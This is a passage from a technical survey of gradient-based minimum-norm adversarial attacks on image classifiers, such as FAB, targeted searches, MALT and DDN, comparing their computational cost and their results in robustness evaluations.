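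If no valid image lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves every pixel that affects the gap to whichever limit reduces the gap most. This doesn't always help, because FAB ignores the range when choosing the rival. In the same example, B is nearest by the formula but unreachable. FAB moves to $(0,\,0.45)$, where B is still nearest by the formula, so it stays there even though C is reachable. FAB is unlikely to get stuck this way on real images, where thousands of pixels affect every gap.

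**The biased step.** Moving by $\delta_i$ alone is the shortest way from the current point to the hyperplane, but it lets the search drift away from the original input. $P(x)$ would be the minimal perturbation's end point if the hyperplane were the true boundary. However, FAB computed the hyperplane at $x_i$, and it may be inaccurate as far away as $P(x)$. The step is therefore a weighted average of the two:

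$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{clip}\bigl[(1-\alpha)(x_i+\eta\,\delta_i)+\alpha\,(x+\eta\,\delta_{\text{orig}})\bigr],$$

$$\alpha=\min\left\{\frac{\|\delta_i\|_p}{\|\delta_i\|_p+\|\delta_{\text{orig}}\|_p},\ \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

When $x_i$ is close to the hyperplane, $\alpha$ is small and the step stays near $x_i$. Otherwise, the cap $\alpha_{\max}$ limits how far the step moves towards $P(x)$. Croce and Hein set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

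The extrapolation factor $\eta$ pushes both moves slightly past the hyperplane, so that the step is more likely to cross the true boundary. Croce and Hein use $\eta=1.05$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and $\eta=1.3$ with $\alpha_{\max}=0.05$ on Restricted ImageNet.

**The backward step.** If the classifier gets $x_{i+1}$ wrong, FAB saves it if it is the closest misclassified point so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input:

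$$x_{i+1}\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,x+\beta\,x_{i+1},\qquad \beta=0.9 .$$

From there, the next iteration approaches the boundary again, closer to $x$.

In the variant of the three-rival example where B levels off, the first two iterations move towards B, as in DeepFool. The third iteration crosses C's boundary, and the distance then keeps falling.

| Iteration | Distance of the misclassified point from the origin |
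|---|---|
| 3 | 0.809 |
| 4 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.745 |
| 13 | 0.689 |

The true minimum is 0.68. SuperDeepFool reaches it with a single projection because C's boundary is flat, whereas FAB approaches it gradually. On a curved boundary, FAB has the advantage of computing a new hyperplane at every iteration.

**The final search.** Extrapolation leaves the best point slightly beyond the boundary, so FAB finishes with a line search. Suppose the best point $x_{\text{out}}$ belongs to class $s$, which leads $c$ by $u$ there and trails it by $v$ at the original input. If the gap changed linearly along the line between them, the scores would tie at

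$$x_{\text{out}}-\frac{u}{u+v}\,(x_{\text{out}}-x).$$

FAB tests this point and uses it to replace the endpoint on the same side of the boundary. It does this three times, using one forward pass each time. In the example, the search reduces the perturbation from 0.689 to 0.683. The signs in the formula are worth checking before implementing it, because the version printed in the paper subtracts $v$ from $u$ in the denominator, which would cause division by zero when the two are equal.

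The steps so far are deterministic, so repeating them from the same input would give the same answer. FAB therefore begins each restart at a random point. The point's distance from the input is half the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, or half of a preset distance if no run has succeeded yet.

### What each addition contributes

Croce and Hein added these components to DeepFool one at a time, using $\ell_\infty$ attacks on an MNIST network trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The biased step improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step, the bias also improved results for the same number of restarts. Restarts improved the results further.

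The figures below, from their full results, give the percentage of images the network still classified correctly at a given perturbation size. Lower values mean the attack found more of the existing perturbations.

| Network | Norm and size | DeepFool | FAB, 1 run | FAB, 10 runs | FAB, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | $\ell_2$, 0.2 | 51.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 | 37.3 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 21.2 |
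| MNIST, $\ell_2$-trained | $\ell_2$, 2.5 | 67.4 | 45.6 | 41.8 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$-trained | $\ell_\infty$, 0.35 | 89.8 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 23.8 |
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$-trained | $\ell_2$, 1.5 | 93.0 | 47.0 | 20.6 | 12.2 |

On the normally trained network, one run achieves almost all of the gain, and a hundred times the computation lowers the $\ell_2$ figure by 0.6 points. On the $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network, restarts make a large difference, and the result is still falling at 100 runs. Comparing one run with ten on a sample of images takes little computation and shows whether restarts help much on a given network.

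Even with 100 runs, FAB can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. On the $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST network at a perturbation size of 0.325, FAB reduced accuracy only to 81.3%, while a fixed-budget attack with 50 restarts reduced it to 64.2%.

### Multiplying the scores by a constant

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change any decision or minimal perturbation. Croce and Hein prove that FAB's output doesn't change either, because linearised distances don't depend on the scale of the scores and the remaining steps depend only on the geometry. The same holds for DeepFool and SuperDeepFool.

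It doesn't apply to attacks that follow the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. If $p_k$ is the softmax probability of rival $k$, the gradient of that loss is

$$-\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,\nabla g_k .$$

For a correctly classified input, scaling up the scores pushes every $p_k$ in this sum towards zero. With a gap of 110, $p_k$ is at most $e^{-110}$, about $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. The attack then has no direction to follow, so the network appears robust.

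Croce and Hein demonstrate this with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues had proposed as a defence in 2020.

| Attack | Step size | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy, original scores | $\varepsilon/10$ | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, original scores | $\varepsilon/2$ | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy, scores divided by a million | $\varepsilon/10$ | 12.9% |
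| PGD on cross-entropy, scores divided by a million | $\varepsilon/2$ | 2.5% |
| FAB, original scores | none to set | 0.3% |

The 90.2% is almost entirely a numerical artefact, since dividing the scores by a constant does not change the classifier's decisions. FAB reached 0.3% without rescaling or tuning. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% under PGD on their own loss, so even an attack using a loss chosen for the network missed perturbations for about 31% of the images.

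Scale invariance protects only against this kind of failure. If a network's gradients are zero or point in unhelpful directions for some other reason, FAB's hyperplane is useless. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based attacks in general, including SuperDeepFool, have the same weakness.

### The cost of FAB with many classes

FAB compares the rival classes in each of its 100 iterations, whereas DeepFool does so only two or three times, so the number of classes affects FAB's running time far more. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, which treats computing the whole $K$-row Jacobian as a single backward pass. The table compares that count with one that includes a separate backward pass for each rival, for a single run of 100 iterations at 10 milliseconds per pass.

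| Classes | Passes by the stated count | Passes with one gradient per rival | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1,100 | 11 seconds |
| 1,000 | 300 | 100,100 | 17 minutes |
| 21,841 | 300 | 2,184,200 | 6 hours |

The standard version of FAB in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, runs one backward pass per class in a loop, including one for the current class, and stores all $K$ gradients for every image in the batch. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 50 images at 224 × 224, these gradients alone take 30 GB.

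Published gradient counts for FAB are also inconsistent. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues list 10,000 gradients for 1,000 iterations on MNIST, which is ten per iteration. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, which also has ten classes, they list 100, which matches one per iteration over 100 iterations. Their ImageNet figure of 900 would be nine per iteration over 100 iterations, far below the 999 per iteration needed for a full comparison. The ratio of FAB's gradient count to another attack's therefore means little unless both are counted the same way.

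Croce and Hein's own ImageNet results come from Restricted ImageNet, which merges related ImageNet labels into nine broad classes and leaves out the rest. FAB improved on DeepFool there too. Averaged over three networks and five perturbation sizes, the share of images still classified correctly was 45.7% with DeepFool and 33.2% with FAB under $\ell_2$, and 35.6% and 27.8% under $\ell_\infty$. These results show that FAB works on large images, but they don't test it with a thousand classes, because each iteration compared the original class with only eight others.

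The shortcuts for DeepFool's comparison also work for FAB because, after choosing a rival, FAB needs only that rival's gradient. A shortlist of nine rivals cuts the 1,000-class run to 1,100 passes, with the same risk of leaving out the nearest class. The version of FAB that handles one rival at a time needs no comparison.

The Torchattacks version also needs different settings to measure minimal distances. It runs ten iterations by default instead of 100 and omits the final search. It discards any perturbation larger than its `eps` parameter and returns the original image. The default of 8/255 applies even under $\ell_2$, where it is far too small for most images. Raising `eps` solves this, but the code then skips restarts for any image where the first run succeeded, so restarts can't shrink those perturbations. A separate line search on the returned images makes up for the missing final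 search.

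## Running a separate search for each target class

Standard FAB compares all the rival classes at every iteration. For classifiers with many classes, Croce and Hein propose a targeted version that fixes one rival class before the search begins. They repeat the search for several rival classes and keep the smallest perturbation.

If each search found the exact minimum distance to its target class, searching every target class would give the exact minimal perturbation. In practice, each search is approximate, and running the 999 searches per image that ImageNet would require usually takes too much compute. The result therefore depends on how good the searches are and which target classes they cover.

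### Targeted FAB

Targeted FAB linearises only the score difference $f_t-f_c$ between the target class $t$ and the current class $c$, so it can compute the gradient with a single backward pass. The projections, the biased step, the backward step and the final search are the same as in standard FAB. Any misclassification counts as a success, even into a class other than $t$. The first run targets the class with the second-highest score at the original input, and each later run targets the next class in that ranking.

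In the variant of the three-rival example where B's score levels off, the order by score is A, B, C. Targeted FAB gives these $\ell_2$ results:

| Target | Size of the perturbation | Class reached |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A |
| B | 0.85 | C |
| C | 0.68 | C |

The search towards B changes only $x_2$ and enters C's region at 0.85, before B's score can tie at 1. The search towards C finds the true minimum, because C's boundary is flat. Searching one target therefore gives a perturbation of size 1, searching two gives 0.85, and it takes three to reach 0.68. Standard FAB reached 0.683 in a single search, so a targeted version can do worse if it leaves out the class with the nearest boundary.

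A run of 100 iterations takes 303 passes, including three for the final search. The totals below are for one image at 10 milliseconds per pass.

| Targets | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 303 | 3 seconds |
| 9 | 2,727 | 27 seconds |
| 100 | 30,300 | 5 minutes |
| 999 | 302,697 | 50 minutes |

These figures depend on the number of targets $T$, not on $K$. With 1,000 classes, nine targeted runs take about 1/37 as many passes as one full run of standard FAB, but targeting all 999 other classes takes three times as many as the full run. Standard FAB with a shortlist of nine classes takes 1,100 passes, so nine targeted runs are worth their extra computation only if they find smaller perturbations.

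### Targeted and standard searches compared

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of its four attacks use target classes, and both target the nine incorrect classes with the highest scores. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) count the passes through the network for an image on which all four attacks run in full.

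| Attack in AutoAttack | Targets | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD (PGD with an automatic step size) on the cross-entropy loss | none | 200 |
| APGD, targeted | 9 | 1,800 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack (random changes to square patches, without gradients) | none | 5,000 |

To decide whether to use targets, Croce and Hein ran the untargeted attacks with five random restarts and the targeted versions with nine targets. They measured the share of images each network still classified correctly at a fixed perturbation size.

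| Attack | Data | Networks | Targeted better | Equal | Targeted worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| FAB | MNIST | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| APGD | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| APGD | CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| APGD | MNIST | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

For FAB on CIFAR-10, the median gain from targeting is about 0.3 percentage points, and the largest is 4.7. On MNIST, the targeted version is worse by 0.5 to 2.3 points on eight of the nine networks.

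The FAB paper states that targeted FAB is almost always better than standard FAB on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the AutoAttack paper has no results for standard FAB on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, because the Jacobian for standard FAB required too much computation and memory. The evidence comparing the two therefore comes entirely from CIFAR-10, where nine targets cover every other class. It shows that separate searches can beat a joint one, but not whether nine targets are enough on ImageNet, where there are 999 other classes.

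The targeted and untargeted versions also used different amounts of computation. If we count one backward pass per rival class, five standard FAB runs take about 5,500 passes on CIFAR-10, twice as many as nine targeted runs, so the targeted version did better with less computation. Targeted APGD used 1,800 passes and untargeted APGD used 1,000, so some of the targeted version's gain, including the drop from 32.0% to 27.7% on an $\ell_\infty$-trained ImageNet network, may come from the extra passes.

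### Why following the leading rival can fail

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) explain why separate searches can help. Their fixed-budget attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD with a different target class $t$ at each restart to increase $f_t-f_c$. The ordinary alternative increases the margin loss, $\max_{k\neq c}f_k-f_c$, so it targets whichever other class has the highest score at the current point.

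Their example has one input value and two rival classes. The input can change by any $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and the gaps are $1-0.5\,\delta$ to rival 1 and $1+1.5\,\delta$ to rival 2. The gap to rival 1 never reaches zero in this range, since it is still 0.5 at $\delta=1$. The gap to rival 2 reaches zero at about $\delta=-0.67$.

If the ordinary attack starts at a positive $\delta$, rival 1 has the higher score, so the attack moves right and gets stuck at $\delta = 1$. If it starts at a negative $\delta$, it moves left and succeeds. Two random starts therefore succeed 75% of the time, while one run per target always succeeds. In a more extreme version, where rival 2 scores higher than rival 1 over only a small part of the range, two random starts succeed 25% of the time.

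DeepFool and standard FAB would not make this mistake if they started from the original input. They compare linearised distances, which are 2 for rival 1 and 0.67 for rival 2, so they would move left. The example is a stronger argument against following the highest rival score than against comparing linearised distances at each step.

Gowal and colleagues also tested random linear classifiers with one input value and three classes. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept the cases in which some permitted perturbation changed the decision. Across a million repetitions, the ordinary attack with two restarts succeeded 96.16% of the time, compared with 100% for MultiTargeted. The ordinary attack always succeeded when both other classes were reachable, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. Robust classifiers tend to have few reachable classes, so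 the ordinary attack may miss more adversarial perturbations on the networks that look most robust.

### The theorem and its limits

MultiTargeted's perfect score follows from a theorem. If the classifier's scores are linear and the search set is convex, running the attack against all $K-1$ rivals finds the perturbation in the set that gives some rival the largest possible lead. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The usual limits on perturbation size under $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ define convex sets, and so does the valid pixel range.

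The difference between two linear scores is linear, and a search that keeps increasing a linear function over a convex set can't get stuck below the maximum. Each run therefore finds the largest lead its target can have, and the largest of these is the overall maximum. The margin loss is a maximum of several linear functions and can have separate peaks of different heights, so the result of a search on it depends on the starting point.

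For linear scores, though, the distance formula gives the answer without a search, so the theorem is useful mainly as a guide to networks that are nearly linear around the input.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when the attack tries fewer than $K-1$ targets. In the original three-rival example, the scores are exactly linear and B is the nearest rival, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5. With a budget of 0.6, an attack that tries only the runner-up, A, moves from the origin to $(0.6,\,0)$, where A still trails by 0.4. It then wrongly reports that no adversarial example exists. Gowal and colleagues suggest saving time by trying only the $T$ highest-scoring targets, but the theorem doesn't cover that version.

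If a network isn't linear, each search can get stuck even with the right target. Gowal and colleagues tested how close to linear their networks were by collecting gradients at 100 random points around each of several test images. If these gradients mostly lie along a few directions, the network behaves almost linearly near that image. Their robust CIFAR-10 networks behaved this way, but two of their three MNIST networks were much less linear.

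The MNIST results fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 0.3, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The two middle columns use equal budgets, and the last uses nine times that budget.

| MNIST network | Ordinary PGD, 180 restarts | MultiTargeted, 20 restarts per target | MultiTargeted, 180 restarts per target |
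|---|---|---|---|
| Published robust network | 88.49 | 88.89 | 88.45 |
| Similar size, trained by Gowal and colleagues | 91.98 | 92.96 | 92.05 |
| Smaller and more nearly linear | 74.13 | 73.56 | 73.11 |

On the two less linear networks, extra random starts helped more than a separate search for each target class. This probably explains why targeted FAB did worse on MNIST, where restarts had made a large difference to standard FAB on an $\ell_\infty$-trained network.

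### Results with a thousand classes

On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained networks with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of up to 16/255. MultiTargeted used 20 restarts of 200 steps for each of the top $T$ rival classes, and ordinary PGD used $20T$ restarts of the same length. For $T \geq 2$, MultiTargeted left fewer images correctly classified on all three networks.

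The choice of attack also changed how two defences compared. Under ordinary PGD, a network with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than a standard network from the same researchers, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equal. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network has fewer reachable rival classes, the condition under which ordinary PGD did worst in the random linear test.

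These results show that adding a second target improves success more than adding 20 restarts to an attack that follows the leading rival. The experiment did not include a run against all 999 rivals, so it can't show whether the top few include the nearest one. Because the results measure success within a fixed budget, they also provide little evidence of how close the perturbations are to minimal.

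### Which rivals to target

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, measured how much less effective a fixed-budget attack is when it targets only the top few rival classes. They attacked adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and compared the results for each shortened list with those from targeting every rival class.

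| Data | Classes | Successes kept with 3 targets | With 5 targets | Time with 3 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.13% | 99.78% | 33.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 98.78% | 99.67% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.49% | 99.82% | 3.1% |

Limiting the search to three targets lost no more with 100 classes than with ten, which is encouraging for larger label sets. But a fixed-budget attack succeeds if any target leads to a misclassification within the budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack needs the closest one. For example, if two target classes are at distances 0.3 and 0.5 and the budget is 0.6, a fixed-budget attack can succeed by trying only the further class, but a minimum-norm attack that does the same gives a result 67% too large.

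The attack by Gao and colleagues saves time partly by trying the target classes in order of score and stopping at the first success. A minimum-norm attack can't stop there, because a later target may give a smaller perturbation.

#### Ordering by linearised distance

Melamed and colleagues' method, MALT, orders the targets by linearised distance instead of score. It takes the 100 other classes with the highest scores, computes one gradient for each at the original image, and runs targeted APGD against the nine with the smallest linearised distances. Unlike DeepFool and standard FAB, MALT compares these distances only once.

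MALT succeeded on some ImageNet images where AutoAttack had failed. For two of these images, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score, so a shortlist of the nine highest-scoring classes would have missed them. Across five robust ImageNet networks, MALT lowered the share of correctly classified images by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points compared with AutoAttack, or one to three images out of 5,000. The larger benefit was speed, since MALT needed 1,900 passes and the whole of AutoAttack needed 9,727.

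Melamed and colleagues compared all 1,000 classes instead of the top 100 on only one network, and the result stayed at 59.84%. This suggests that 100 candidates were enough for that network, at least with a fixed limit on perturbation size. The minimal distance could still be wrong, because an image can count as a success at 4/255 even when the search has missed a class that a smaller perturbation would reach.

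MALT's ordering has two weaknesses. It uses the $\ell_2$ distance formula, although the tests measure perturbations in $\ell_\infty$, and it assumes that gradients change little on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues suspect that networks are less linear around images that are hard to attack, where the choice of target matters most.

MALT's ordering can also supply targets for FAB. In the example where B levels off, it puts B first, C second and A last, so reaching 0.68 takes two targeted runs instead of three. The 100 gradients take a third as many passes as one FAB run of 100 iterations, so the ordering adds little to the total. In the only published result for the combination, on one ImageNet network, MALT with targeted FAB did slightly worse than MALT with APGD, leaving 60.64% of images correctly classified compared with 59.84%. That test doesn't compare the two orderings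 for FAB, so it is unclear how much MALT's ordering would shrink FAB's perturbations.

#### Committing to a single target

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) studied black-box attacks, which use the classifier's outputs but not its gradients. The method runs a few untargeted iterations, then commits to targeting the highest-scoring wrong class. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this raised the success rate of SimBA, an attack that tries one small change at a time, from 43% to 70%.

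Choosing a random target reduced SimBA's success rate to 14%. In a separate test, targeting the runner-up class at the original image succeeded 79% of the time, almost as often as targeting the class chosen after a few iterations (80%). Random targets are therefore a poor choice when the budget is small, but a random sample of classes is still useful for checking whether an ordered list misses closer rivals.

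Committing to one target gave no advantage over the margin loss. Square Attack with that loss succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without the method. Tariolle and Yger also found no significant benefit on two adversarially trained networks. This agrees with the ImageNet results for MultiTargeted, where the gain began at two targets. The benefit seems to come from trying several targets, since a single target mostly does what the margin loss already does.

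### Dividing the budget between targets, restarts and iterations

With $T$ targets, $R$ runs per target and $N$ iterations per run, targeted FAB takes $TR(3N+3)$ passes. AutoAttack allows about 2,700 passes, which is enough for any one of the following.

| Targets | Runs per target | Iterations per run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 29 |
| 9 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 302 |

Searching more target classes reduces the risk of leaving out the one with the nearest decision boundary. Using more restarts reduces the risk of getting stuck on a distant part of that class's boundary. Running more iterations brings each perturbation closer to the nearest point on the part of the boundary that the search has reached.

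When a network is nearly linear around the input, the evidence supports searching more target classes before adding restarts. Gowal and colleagues found that, for the CIFAR-10 networks, one run per target beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts, and that further restarts and steps brought diminishing returns. On strongly curved networks, such as the robust MNIST ones, a larger share of the compute should go to restarts.

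The easiest way to reduce computation is to run fewer iterations. Croce and Hein report that FAB usually gets good results within a few steps, though on some networks a longer run improves them significantly. It is therefore sensible to give many targets a short run, then use the remaining passes on the few that returned the smallest perturbations. No published experiment tests this plan for targeted FAB, and it would abandon a target class whose search starts slowly. Scionis and colleagues automate a related decision, how to divide queries among whole attacks, which belongs with the comparison of methods given equal computation.

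A small trial can settle how to divide computation among targets, restarts and iterations for a particular network. On 100 images, one can run nine targets once each, then make three more runs that each double one of these quantities. Each new run takes about twice as many passes as the first. Keeping the smaller of the old and new distances for each image shows which change shrinks the perturbations most. If doubling the number of targets helps on many images, the original list was too short.

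## Methods that need one gradient per step whatever the number of classes

A targeted search needs only one backward pass per step because it follows a single gap. An untargeted search also needs only one if it combines all the scores into a single number, called a loss, and follows its gradient. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) counted the passes of three attacks that work this way. Each took 100 forward and 100 backward passes for 100 iterations, both on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Standard FAB took 1,000 backward passes for 100 iterations on CIFAR-10.

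At 10 milliseconds per forward or backward pass, 100 iterations take two seconds per image. A small part of the work still grows with $K$, because the last layer computes a score for every class. With 2,048 features and 100,000 classes, that takes 205 million multiplications, about 5% of the roughly four billion in the rest of a ResNet-50.

### Two losses and their gradients

The margin loss is the lead of the strongest rival over the current class. If $r$ is the rival with the highest score at the current point, then

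$$M(x)=\max_{k\neq c}f_k(x)-f_c(x)=-g_r(x),\qquad \nabla M=-\nabla g_r .$$

As long as the other rival classes score lower than $r$, their scores don't affect this loss, so their gradients aren't needed. The attack changes the input to increase $M$, and the input is misclassified once $M$ is positive.

Cross-entropy includes every class:

$$H(x)=-f_c(x)+\log\sum_{i}e^{f_i(x)},\qquad \nabla H=-\nabla f_c+\sum_i p_i\nabla f_i=-\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\nabla g_k .$$

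Here $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$, and the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient is a weighted sum of all the gap gradients, with more weight on more probable rival classes.

One backward pass is enough for this mixture because the weights are applied before the pass goes through the network's layers. The software first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the $K$ scores, which needs only the scores themselves. It then propagates these $K$ derivatives back through the layers together. For the margin loss, the derivatives are 1 for the leading rival, −1 for the current class and 0 for the others. The result is a single weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, and the individual rows can't be recovered from it.

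Gowal and colleagues found that the two losses perform about equally well on most networks, with the margin loss slightly better on some. The margin loss is also safer for very confident networks, where the weights $p_k$ can round to zero.

### Heading for the wrong boundary

Without the separate gradients, the search can't compare linearised distances. In the original three-rival example, A is the runner-up at the origin, but B has the nearest boundary, at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5. The table shows the first direction each loss gives, and the weights are each rival's share of the mixture.

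| Loss | Weights of A, B and C | First direction | First boundary on that line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | A, at 1.0 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 | (0.57, 0.82) | B, at 0.61 |
| Cross-entropy, scores multiplied by 50 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | A, at 1.0 |

With the margin loss, the search moves along $x_1$. A has the highest score among the other classes until the search reaches its boundary, so the gradient never points towards B. The search returns a perturbation of size 1.0, twice the minimum. DeepFool with a shortlist of one class gives the same result.

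Cross-entropy does better here because B's score rises four times as fast as A's, so a quarter of the weight is enough to turn the search towards B. But A and C still pull it sideways. If the search stays as close to the origin as it can while changing the decision, it settles near $(0.14,\,0.50)$, at a distance of 0.52, which is 4% farther than necessary.

Multiplying all the scores by 50 removes this advantage, because A then has almost all the weight and the search ends there. Whether a search using cross-entropy reaches the nearer rival therefore depends on how confident the network's predictions are.

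### When a change of leader or a restart helps

The margin loss can still find the nearest boundary if a different rival becomes the strongest during the search. In the example, C overtakes A at 1.2 on the $x_1$ axis. A first step of length 1.5 passes that point and lands at $(1.5,\,0)$, so the search turns towards C. As it moves back towards the origin, B overtakes C at a distance of about 0.78, and the search ends at B's boundary with the correct distance of 0.5. If the first step is shorter than 1.2, the search stays with A.

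A long first step is therefore sometimes better than a short one, but only if it reaches a region where a class with a nearer decision boundary scores highest among the rivals. In MultiTargeted's one-dimensional example, the search is stuck on one side of the input, and its path contains no such region.

Restarting from random points is another remedy, and it works well in two dimensions. B already leads at about 20% of the points within 0.5 of the origin, and a search from any of them ends at B. Five random starts therefore find the minimum at least two-thirds of the time.

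For images, a random start rarely changes which rival leads. If the scores are roughly linear, moving a distance $r$ in a random direction typically changes a gap by about $r\,\|\nabla g_k\|_2/\sqrt d$. For 224 × 224 colour images, $\sqrt d$ is about 388, so starting at half the distance to a rival's boundary changes that rival's gap by only about 0.13%. Restarts can still help when gradients vary from place to place, because a new starting point can change the search direction. On nearly linear networks, running the same method towards several chosen classes works better than restarting.

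### Controlling the size of the perturbation

Each method below takes one forward and one backward pass per step. Increasing a loss makes the misclassification more confident but doesn't keep the perturbation small, and the methods differ mainly in how they keep it small.

| Method | What it adjusts | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | A penalty weight, by repeating the whole search | $\ell_2$ in its best-known version |
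| DDN | A radius, at every step | $\ell_2$ |
| FMN | A radius, at every step | $\ell_0,\ \ell_1,\ \ell_2,\ \ell_\infty$ |
| APGD_min | A radius, at every step | $\ell_1,\ \ell_2,\ \ell_\infty$ |
| ALMA | A penalty weight, at every step | $\ell_1,\ \ell_2$ and two perceptual distances |
| PDGD | A penalty weight, at every step | $\ell_2$ |
| PDPGD | A penalty weight, at every step | $\ell_0,\ \ell_1,\ \ell_2,\ \ell_\infty$ |
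| σ-zero | A cut-off below which changes become zero | $\ell_0$ |

### Carlini–Wagner: searching for a penalty weight

The penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty based on the classifier's log probability. Carlini and Wagner based the penalty on the gap to the leading rival instead:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+\lambda\,\max\{g_r(x+\delta),\,0\}.$$

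To stay within the valid range, the attack writes each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh v+1)$ and searches over $v$, which can take any value.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Suppose the gap to one rival is linear, with value $g$ at the input and a gradient of length $w$. Moving a distance $t$ towards the boundary gives a sum of $t^2+\lambda(g-wt)$, which is smallest at $t=\lambda w/2$. The search therefore reaches the boundary, at $t=g/w$, only if $\lambda$ is at least $2g/w^2$. In the three-rival example, this threshold is 2 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.27 for C. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes the thresholds ten times smaller, so a value of $\lambda$ that works for one network can fail for another.

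The search never crosses the boundary if the weight is too small, but if it is too large, the penalty dominates and the perturbation tends to be larger than necessary. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) plots the best weights for MNIST images, which ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher weights.

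The attack therefore uses binary search to try several weights, running a complete optimisation for each. The usual setting is nine weights with up to 10,000 steps each, but many runs stop early. On an ImageNet Inception-v3 network, Rony and colleagues measured an average of 21,309 gradients per image, and the attack took over 35 hours for 1,000 images. The median $\ell_2$ perturbation size was 0.398. Carlini and Wagner's own ImageNet experiment used targeted runs, which always reached the chosen class, and the average perturbation size was 0.96.

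Longer runs may not help. When Rony and colleagues raised the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 steps per weight in their ALMA experiments on three ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, the typical median stayed at 0.57.

### DDN: a radius instead of a penalty

Rony and colleagues proposed Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) to avoid the search over weights. At each step, the gradient determines the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length, the radius $\varepsilon$, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure.

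The pseudocode for an untargeted run of $N$ steps is:

1. Set $\delta=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$.
2. Repeat $N$ times:
   1. Run the network forward at $x+\delta$. If the point is misclassified and closer than the best so far, save it.
   2. Run one backward pass to obtain the cross-entropy gradient $u=\nabla H(x+\delta)$.
   3. Update the direction: $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,u/\|u\|_2$.
   4. If the point tested in step 2.1 was misclassified, set $\varepsilon\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon$. Otherwise, set $\varepsilon\leftarrow(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon$.
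   5. Rescale to the new radius: $\delta\leftarrow\varepsilon\,\delta/\|\delta\|_2$.
   6. Clip $x+\delta$ to the valid range.
3. Test the last point as well, and return the closest misclassified point.

The step size $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve, slowly at first and at the end. Dividing the gradient by its norm makes each step independent of that norm, which can grow by several orders of magnitude as the iterate leaves the flat region of the cross-entropy loss.

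The factor $\gamma$ is 0.05 so that the radius can shrink from 1 to the smallest possible change within 100 steps. The smallest change to an 8-bit image moves one value by one level, or 1/255, and rounding allows the search to stop at 1.5/255. Solving $(1-\gamma)^{100}=1.5/255$ gives $\gamma\approx0.05$. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, and each pair multiplies the radius by $(1+\gamma)(1-\gamma)=0.9975$, so the search continues to test slightly smaller perturbations.

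On Inception-v3, DDN with 100 steps succeeded on 99.6% of images, with a median perturbation size of 0.323, and took under ten minutes for 1,000 images. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded on every image, but the median fell only to 0.319. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a higher median, 0.398, and needed many times more computation.

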